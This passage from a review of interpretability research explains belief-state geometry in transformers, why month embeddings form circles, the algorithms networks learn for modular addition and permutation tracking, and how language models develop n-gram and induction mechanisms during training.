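Another question is what information a network needs to predict well. This is easiest to work out for a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states at random and produces a token with each move. A simple one has three states. In state A it produces 0 and moves to B, in B it produces 1 and moves to C, and in C it produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. An observer sees only the digits and has to infer the state.

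At first, each state has probability 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, the process can't have been in A. It was in B with a joint probability of 1/3, or in C with a joint probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. Since B leads to C and C leads to A, the process is now in C with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and each new digit updates them by Bayes' rule:

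new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, prints *x* and moves to state *j*.

| Digits seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
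| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would therefore lose information it needs to predict the following one. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle, and the process determines which points an observer can reach.

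Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this theory in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to predict the geometry of activations in small transformers. They trained each transformer to predict the next token of a hidden Markov process, then looked for a linear map from its activations to the correct belief states. In one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal within the triangle, and a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so it wasn't an artefact of the linear fit.

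Another process prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. No single layer contained the whole geometry, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to recover it.

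Belief states are an example of structure whose form doesn't depend on the training data. Bayes' rule is the same for every process, but the process determines which beliefs arise and what shape they make. An ideal predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures, but it doesn't have to do so linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The data can explain what information a good predictor needs, but the linear form in trained transformers must also depend on the architecture or the learning rule.

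### Many processes with the same statistics

The statistics of the data don't determine a unique hidden process either. In the example above, one could split state A into two identical copies and choose between them at random without changing the probability of any sequence of digits. Theorists usually choose the smallest process that gives the right probabilities, but there may be several equally small ones.

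Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, showed that two ordinary transducers with identical behaviour can have such different internal structures that no map relates them even approximately. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces random outputs, much like a hidden Markov process that the actions can influence.

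For two restricted kinds of transducer, however, earlier work had shown that each behaviour has a unique smallest machine. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the output together determine the next state, as they do for belief states. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors, and the machine may use negative numbers where an ordinary one needs probabilities. Cifuentes proved that this uniqueness is robust to small errors. For linear transducers of finite dimension, if two behaviours differ by a sufficiently small ε, one can map the smallest machine for one onto the smallest machine for the other with an error of at most a constant times ε. The result for predictive transducers is similar but needs further assumptions.

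This appears to conflict with Nielsen and colleagues' theorem, but Cifuentes uses a different measure of differences in behaviour and considers only the smallest machines. A trained network may contain a larger machine with redundant states, or no such machine at all. The belief states in small transformers are evidence for the predictive kind, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer in a network.

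### Belief states for processes that the network never trained on

Shai and colleagues tested their transformers on the same processes they had trained them on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models' training data are unlikely to have contained them. A linear map from the activations still recovered the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions.

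To check whether the models use this information, Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations that encodes the belief. Predictions stayed about as accurate when they inserted the appropriate belief, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. The models' predictions were still imperfect, and those of Qwen3.5-9B were typically about as accurate as those of a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters. The researchers had selected processes that the models predict well, so the results don't show how often belief states appear in general.

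These geometries reflect the process in the prompt, and nobody could have predicted their shapes from the statistics of the training text. Training on human text seems to have given the models a general ability to infer hidden states, which they apply to whatever sequence they receive.

There is much less evidence for ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in large pretrained models. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

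### Why the months form a circle

For some ordinary words, one can derive the geometry of a model's representations from counts of words in the text. Language models tend to place the months of the year on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to how often months occur near each other (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*).

They start with word embedding models, which are simpler than language models. Such a model gives each word a single vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur close together. For two words *i* and *j*, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the frequency of the pair. If the model has enough dimensions, training makes the inner product of the two vectors approximately

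Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This is close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' proposed end point. With fewer dimensions, the model keeps only the strongest patterns in the table M.

How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same association as November and December. A simplified example with four seasons shows why this symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these associations as their inner products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the seasons.

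For twelve months, the symmetry gives month *m* the vector

(a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), ...)

apart from an overall scale and rotation. The first two coordinates go round a circle once a year, and the next two go round twice. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association weakens with the interval. If it weakens exponentially, aₙ² is approximately proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the number of half-years over which the association falls to about 37% of its value. For σ = 1, the first circle has 3.7 times the variance of the second, which is why a two-dimensional plot of the months looks circular. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, since they don't repeat.

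Karkada and colleagues also removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the months' associations with such words are enough to reconstruct the circle. The geometry therefore doesn't depend on a few particular sentences, as one would expect if it is independent of the sample.

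The proof covers only word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. Unlike a word embedding, which is a single vector, these models can also use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' representations become more circular from layer to layer.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it more precisely. For the months, they compared the predicted positions with those in embeddings from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

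Storan and colleagues then analysed chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving two chords up by the same interval, or mirroring both so that major chords become minor, roughly preserves how often they occur close together. From these symmetries, they predicted two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91, but they based that prediction on ChordBERT's own similarities between chords instead of on counts from its training data. The ChordBERT result therefore shows that the transformer's representations have the symmetry, but not that the data produced it.

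The theory also predicts a spherical arrangement for stars and other objects in the sky. Embeddings from four astronomy books, totalling only 131,000 tokens, had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions. Storan and colleagues found the predicted patterns in five of seven large language models.

### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

All these studies start from existing text or music, so they can't show what would happen if the statistics were different. Deleting the co-occurrences of months partly addresses this, but leaves the seasonal pattern of the other words in place. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore generated texts with a hidden structure he designed.

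Jerpelea had a language model write texts while he added one of eight unrelated feature directions to its activations, which subtly influenced its choice of words. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text. He also trained two control networks with the same architecture, one on text written without any added directions and the other on text in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven.

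For each network, Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions and tested whether the averages formed a ring. He used only tokens before the first switch in each document. Just after a switch, the activations may still reflect the previous direction, which in the ring text is always a neighbour, so averaging over all tokens would have been misleading. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight items on a ring, the true order fitted best in the network trained on the ring text and ranked near the middle in both controls.

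This is good evidence that the order of events in the data can shape the geometry, since the data was the only relevant difference. But the effect is small. The ring explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, compared with an average of 29% over all 2,520 orders. That average is always two sevenths, because a ring uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight averages can differ. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is weak because the hidden variable has little influence on the text. The experiment also used only one network for each kind of text, so other starting weights might give a different result.

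Other experiments have changed the kinds of sentences in the training data. A network that learns to turn statements into questions, for example, could learn a hierarchical rule or a shortcut. To turn "The dog that can swim can bark" into a question, the hierarchical rule moves the "can" of the main clause, while the shortcut moves the first "can" in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer for "The dog can bark". *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qin and colleagues (2024) varied sentence complexity and found that the composition of the data determines whether networks learn hierarchical rules or shortcuts. The paper also cites several studies in which networks could combine concepts systematically only if those concepts had appeared in varied contexts during training.

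To compare the effects of data and architecture in vision, Conwell, Prince and colleagues measured how well the activations of many image networks predict human brain responses to the same pictures (*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, 2024). When other factors were equal, convolutional networks and transformers predicted these responses about equally well, while the choice of training images made the largest difference. But two networks can predict brain responses equally well and still differ from each other, so this result doesn't show that architecture has little effect on their organisation.

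An older experiment found that the effect of the data can depend on the architecture. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied when training gives networks the ability to learn from examples in their input with no further change to their weights. Transformers acquired this ability when items appeared in bursts and the data contained many rare categories, but recurrent networks trained on the same kind of data did not.

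## Do separately trained networks solve a task by the same mechanism?

Two networks that learn the same task from the same data may still perform it by different mechanisms. In early research on circuits, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that circuits are universal. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) restates this as the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger version, in which networks share the same principles whatever their architecture or starting weights.

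If every training run produced different circuits, researchers would have to analyse each network from scratch and could learn little about large models in general from any one of them.

Similarity scores don't compare mechanisms, so researchers test universality by taking networks apart. A standard test case is modular addition.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 13, 7 + 9 gives 3, just as a 13-hour clock would show 3 o'clock nine hours after 7 o'clock. The network receives each number as a separate token with no indication of its size, so it must learn from examples how the numbers are related.

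Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. It eventually learned to add the other pairs as well, and they worked out how:

- The network places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where w = 2πk/p. Here *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers lie in order round the circle, and with k = 5 each number lies five places after the one before it. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
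- It adds the angles of the two inputs *a* and *b*, using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

- It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

For 7 + 9 modulo 13 at frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 27.7° apart. The number 7 lies at 193.8° and 9 lies at 249.2°. The angles add up to 443.1°, which is one full turn plus 83.1°, the position of 3. But 2 and 4 lie close to 3, so they score almost as high. A second frequency solves this problem:

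| Possible answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 12 | 8 or 11 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.1 | −1.3 |

The right answer scores only 0.11 above the highest-scoring wrong answer at frequency 1 alone. Using both frequencies raises this margin to 1.3, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score less well at the other.

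The transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five, the network did worse than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### Why each run uses different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other random seeds. Each network again added by rotation but used only three or four frequencies, which differed from seed to seed. One network used 17, 32, 42 and 51, so it shared only frequency 42 with the first network.

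The method itself varied much less. Nanda and colleagues changed the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the modulus. Every network that was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and learned to add unseen pairs used some version of rotation. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used up to nine frequencies, and rotation generally described their outputs less well.

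The frequencies can vary because the task hardly favours any of them. If the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by 5 keeps all the sums correct. Modulo 13, for example, 7 + 9 = 3 becomes 9 + 6 = 2. This relabelling turns one frequency into another but leaves the table of sums unchanged, so no frequency fits the table better than any other. The random choice of training pairs breaks this symmetry a little, and the random starting weights also break it.

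A random set of frequencies is also good enough. McCracken and colleagues modelled the score of each answer as a sum of *m* cosines, so that the right answer scores *m*. They proved that *m* randomly drawn frequencies put the right answer ahead of all others by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where *n* is the modulus. For a 90% probability and a lead of a tenth of the maximum score, a modulus of 113 requires six frequencies and a modulus of a million requires only 13. There is therefore little reason for different runs to end up with the same few.

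*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a neuron's starting weights determine its final frequency in networks with one hidden layer and no attention. These weights are random and contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has a strength and a phase (the position of its peak) in both the incoming and the outgoing weights. In a trained neuron, the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one. The paper proves that the frequency that starts out strongest and closest to this relation grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron has only that frequency.

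In their main experiment, with a modulus of 23, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. The seed therefore determined only which neurons had which frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that whether a network uses every frequency depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each input use them all, but adding a hidden layer or using a learned input code reduces the number to a handful, for reasons the researchers don't know.

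The data can also affect which frequencies a network learns. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained preferred frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. The relabelling argument doesn't apply here, because these frequencies put several numbers at the same point on the circle, while the others give each number its own point. At frequency 11, for instance, all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6 share a point.

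### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place the numbers on the same kind of circle can still differ in the next step. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call adding the angles the clock method. They compare it with the pizza method, which they discovered in transformers with constant attention, where every token gets the same attention weight whatever the input. They chose the name "pizza" because the method uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

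A pizza network averages the two points. At frequency 1, the midpoint between 7 and 9 modulo 13 lies at 221.5°. Doubling this angle gives 443.1°, which is again the position of 3. A clock network has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, a pizza network only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute.

The cost is that the midpoint is sometimes close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's score for an answer *c* as

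|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 7 and 9 at frequency 1, that distance is 0.89. For 7 and 0, which lie almost opposite each other, it is 0.12, so a little noise can hide the answer. At frequency 5 the distance for 7 and 0 is 0.57, so having several frequencies helps here too. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

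Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart:

| | What it measures | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether a small change to either input's representation affects the scores in the same way | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | How little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

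A pizza network first adds the two representations, so making the same change to either one has the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other.

They then trained transformers whose attention was a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. The architecture therefore influenced which algorithm the networks used for the same task.

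Neither algorithm accounts for all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for a circular arrangement of the numbers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later work.

### Are they one algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the original theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The approximate version replaces exact remainders with groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle.

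For example, a neuron with frequency 1 that responds most to the answer 3 modulo 13 also responds to nearby answers, so it narrows the answer down to 0–6. A similar neuron with frequency 5 narrows it down to 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11, and one with frequency 3 to 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Only 3 is in all three groups. A real network adds up the neurons' responses instead of comparing lists, but the principle is the same. The account doesn't specify how a neuron comes to respond to its group, so it is compatible with both clocks and pizzas.

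Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim. In their model, a neuron in the first hidden layer receives the sum

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are the phases for the two inputs. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the midpoint of the two numbers and form a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the neurons' inputs depend on both positions separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring. A clock would need a circle at this stage, which the model rules out.

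Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on 703 networks with one hidden layer. Networks with constant attention, networks with ordinary attention, and networks that simply added the two representations typically had the equal phases that produce a disc. The team also found a disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. Only networks that received the two representations side by side typically formed a torus. Because a disc is a projection of a torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four designs use one family of representations.

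Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at what the hidden neurons receive. Two networks could both start with a disc and still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the difference between the inputs. A distance irrelevance of 0.85 also allows some dependence on that difference in clock networks. The later results make it doubtful that clock networks add angles in their attention layer, but they don't contradict the measured differences in output.

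Even the members of one family keep different information. A disc doesn't distinguish 7 + 9 from 9 + 7, because both pairs have the same midpoint, but a torus does. A disc also nearly loses the answer when the two numbers lie opposite each other, which doesn't happen on a torus.

### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

Networks trained on modular addition from different seeds differ mostly in which frequencies they use. In another task, chance can determine which algorithm a network learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow a sequence of permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of objects) and give the resulting order after each one. When there are at least five objects, many other problems that require keeping track of a changing situation can be converted into this one.

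Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four steps:

| Step | Permutation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two | BCA |
| 3 | Swap the first two | CBA |
| 4 | Move the last to the front | ACB |

Some of the networks behaved as if they used an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring permutations before applying them to the objects. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together reverse the order. Combining the two gives the effect of the whole sequence, which turns ABC into ACB. Each layer doubles the number of permutations combined, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100.

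Other networks behaved as if they first worked out the parity of the sequence, which is whether it amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. Steps 1 to 3 are one swap each and step 4 amounts to two, so the total is five, which is odd. An odd number of swaps can only turn ABC into ACB, BAC or CBA, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. The network then finds the right one of the remaining three by combining neighbouring permutations, much as in the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm.

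Replacing activations helped distinguish the algorithms. The experiment changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence in one layer. In associative networks, the stretch that had to be restored to recover the original answer roughly doubled in length from layer to layer. The other networks showed the same doubling when the change preserved the parity of the final order. When the change altered the parity, the whole stretch had to be restored once the early layers had computed parity.

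Other tests divided the networks the same way. In parity-associative networks, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could recover the parity from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored heads by how consistently they did this over sequences of different lengths. With three objects, the highest score was 90% in a parity-associative network and 3% in an associative one. Associative networks tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. These results are consistent with the two algorithms, but Li and colleagues point out that they do not prove that a network uses exactly those steps.

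To find out what determines the algorithm, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models of several sizes. They started some networks from random weights and others from weights already trained on ordinary text, and used up to 12 different orders of the data. For this comparison, they classified the networks early in training by how accuracy fell with sequence length.

Architecture and initialisation had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, while size had little effect. GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when not. In some cases, changing only the order of the data changed the algorithm. The architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode token position,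 so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by training it on another task first. Networks first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Randomly initialised networks always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict text-like sequences in which some permutations tended to occur together. Training on completely random sequences had no such effect, which suggests that the structure of the earlier data matters, not just the extra training.

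The range of algorithms was still narrow. Li and colleagues found no evidence of two others that they had described and that transformers could use in theory, one that applies the permutations strictly one at a time and one that handles a sequence of any length in a fixed number of layers. The parity-associative networks also differed from one another. With three objects, they grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairings varied between networks.

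### Runs that generalise differently

Two networks can perform equally well on familiar inputs and still respond differently to new ones, as the permutation networks did with longer sequences. According to Biderman and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that, near the point where networks acquire an ability, separate runs generalise in a few distinct ways instead of varying smoothly around an average.

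An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. If half the runs solve 95% of new problems and the other half solve 5%, the average is 50%, although no network performs at that level. A single run can also mislead, because it shows only one of the two outcomes.

Biderman and colleagues connect these clusters to work by Juneja and colleagues (2023) on loss basins. A loss basin is a region of possible weights where the network's error stays low, separated from other such regions by higher error. Runs that generalise in the same way tend to end in the same basin. Biderman and colleagues also cite the permutation study as evidence that different clusters have different mechanisms. This connection is plausible, but the studies used different tasks, and a difference in generalisation doesn't by itself show which mechanism a network has.

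### Differences in the network and differences in the tool

The tools researchers use to find features and circuits in a large network can vary too. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose found in 2025. These weights belong to the autoencoder, so two lists of features can differ even if they describe the same network.

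The circle from modular addition shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder describes points on the circle with four features, pointing to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another uses features pointing to 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The first describes the point at 0° with a single feature of strength 1. The second describes it with its features at 45° and 315°, each with a strength of 0.71. Both descriptions are exact, and over the whole circle the two autoencoders use the same number of features on average. But they have no features in common, even though the network has only one circle.

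Comparing features between two networks therefore requires a baseline, which one can get by training several autoencoders on the same network and measuring how many features they share. If autoencoders trained on two different networks share just as many, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks differ. If they share clearly fewer, at least part of the difference comes from the networks.

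Manual analysis has a similar problem. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that networks learn one general algorithm for combining the elements of a mathematical group, a class of tasks that includes modular addition and permutations. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on permutations and described a different algorithm, which sorts the permutations into subsets. Because the training conditions were identical, the disagreement is more likely to come from the analysis than from the networks.

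The same doubt applies to the measures for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues' test for circular arrangements takes the four directions along which the numbers' representations vary most and checks whether each has a single frequency. If two frequencies are about equally strong, these directions can mix them, so a network that uses two perfect circles could fail the test. Some of the 66% of networks that did not count as circular may therefore be less unusual than they seem.

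### The level at which networks agree

Any two networks that solve the same task share some description of what they do. Every successful network in Zhong and colleagues' experiments adds modulo 59, for example, but that description gives no information about how they compute the sum. A shared description is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it also predicts something we could not predict from correct answers alone.

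Rotation passes this test because it predicts which parts of a network we can remove without harm. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more abstract but still predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. Many networks trained on modular addition therefore share an algorithm at this level, but how they carry it out depends on their architecture, and which frequencies they use depends largely on the seed.

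Networks trained separately on permutations agree at a more abstract level. They can differ in whether they compute parity first, which changes how well they handle long sequences, but they share the step of combining neighbouring permutations over longer and longer stretches. Besides predicting correct answers, this shared step explains why the length one has to restore doubles from layer to layer in both kinds of network.

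Larger language models seem to show a similar pattern. According to Biderman and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes and stages of training, and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the specific neurons were not. The study didn't compare seeds, so it can't show whether separate runs of the same model would agree as closely.

The level of description affects which findings can be applied from one network to another. Removing frequency 14 damages the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but should do little to the one that uses 17, 32, 42 and 51. The procedure of finding and removing a network's main frequencies works on both. For a permutation network, one would first have to test which of the two algorithms it uses.

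## Does internal organisation develop in the same order in every network?

Separately trained networks can pass through the same stages of training even if they end up with different mechanisms. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Early in training, their predictions mainly reflect how frequent each word is. Later, they also reflect how frequent pairs of words are, and then longer sequences. Transformers also acquire a mechanism for continuing patterns that occur only in the current text.

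### How researchers study development

A language model's average error, or loss, usually falls smoothly during training, but this average hides most of the variation between examples. Researchers therefore use saved checkpoints to measure the loss on different examples separately. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five transformers with 124 million parameters, each with different starting weights and a different data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the loss on a million tokens at each one. The loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly while the average fell smoothly.

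One can also test checkpoints on artificial text that has only some regularities of real text, as Belrose, Pope and colleagues did in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). Some of their text had tokens in random order at their usual frequencies, so the best way to predict the next token was to ignore the context.

Both methods examine only a network's outputs. It is harder to follow features inside the network, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints can find different features even if the network has hardly changed. A crosscoder avoids this problem by training one sparse autoencoder on many checkpoints at once. It approximates the activations at checkpoint *c* as

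activations at *c* ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(c) + constant

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on the current token and is the same for all checkpoints, while dᵢ(c) is the feature's direction at checkpoint *c*. Training penalises long directions, so a feature's direction shrinks to almost zero length at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations. The length of dᵢ(c) therefore shows when the feature forms and whether it lasts.

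### From word frequencies to longer sequences

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words. An *n*-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous *n* − 1 words in a collection of text. After "the United States of", a unigram model ignores the context and predicts a common word such as "the". A bigram model uses only "of" and probably also predicts "the". A 5-gram model uses all four words and predicts "America".

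After 100 steps of training, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions were coherent sentences. The models' predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

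Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The models' loss on artificial unigram and bigram text first fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as expected if the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that this text lacks. Later in training, it fell below the first low point, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a text while processing it.

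Image networks also learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues edited pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to such edits.

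*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the widest comparison of language models. It covers 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and of two architectures without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. In all three architectures, similarity to *n*-gram models peaked during training in order of increasing *n*. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86–98% of the variation in a model's predictions when the influence of word frequency was at its peak, and at least half of it at the end of training.

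These results concern behaviour, and networks with similar outputs can differ inside. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, therefore searched each transformer for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with nearly all other weights set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough whatever the size of the model, and the first layer contained more of them than any other layer.

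The search also had some success in untrained networks, so finding such a set is only weak evidence that the network uses it. Removing the set from a trained model badly damaged its predictions, which is stronger evidence. In a model with a billion parameters, these sets reproduced bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the whole model most resembled a bigram model. They were still present at the end of training. The network therefore seems to keep its bigram mechanism and build on it.

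### How an induction head works

Counts from the training data can't predict a name that occurs only in the current text. Suppose the text is "Mr Okafor opened the door. Mr", and treat each name as one token. A transformer can predict "Okafor" with two attention heads (units that each perform the attention operation) in different layers:

- At "Okafor", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Mr", and copies information about it. The representation of "Okafor" now includes the fact that it follows "Mr".
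- At the second "Mr", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches tokens that follow "Mr". The key for "Okafor" matches, so the head attends to it.
- The later head copies the value for "Okafor", which raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. In general, it completes "A B ... A" with "B", whatever A and B are, so its computation is non-content-specific in Shea's sense.

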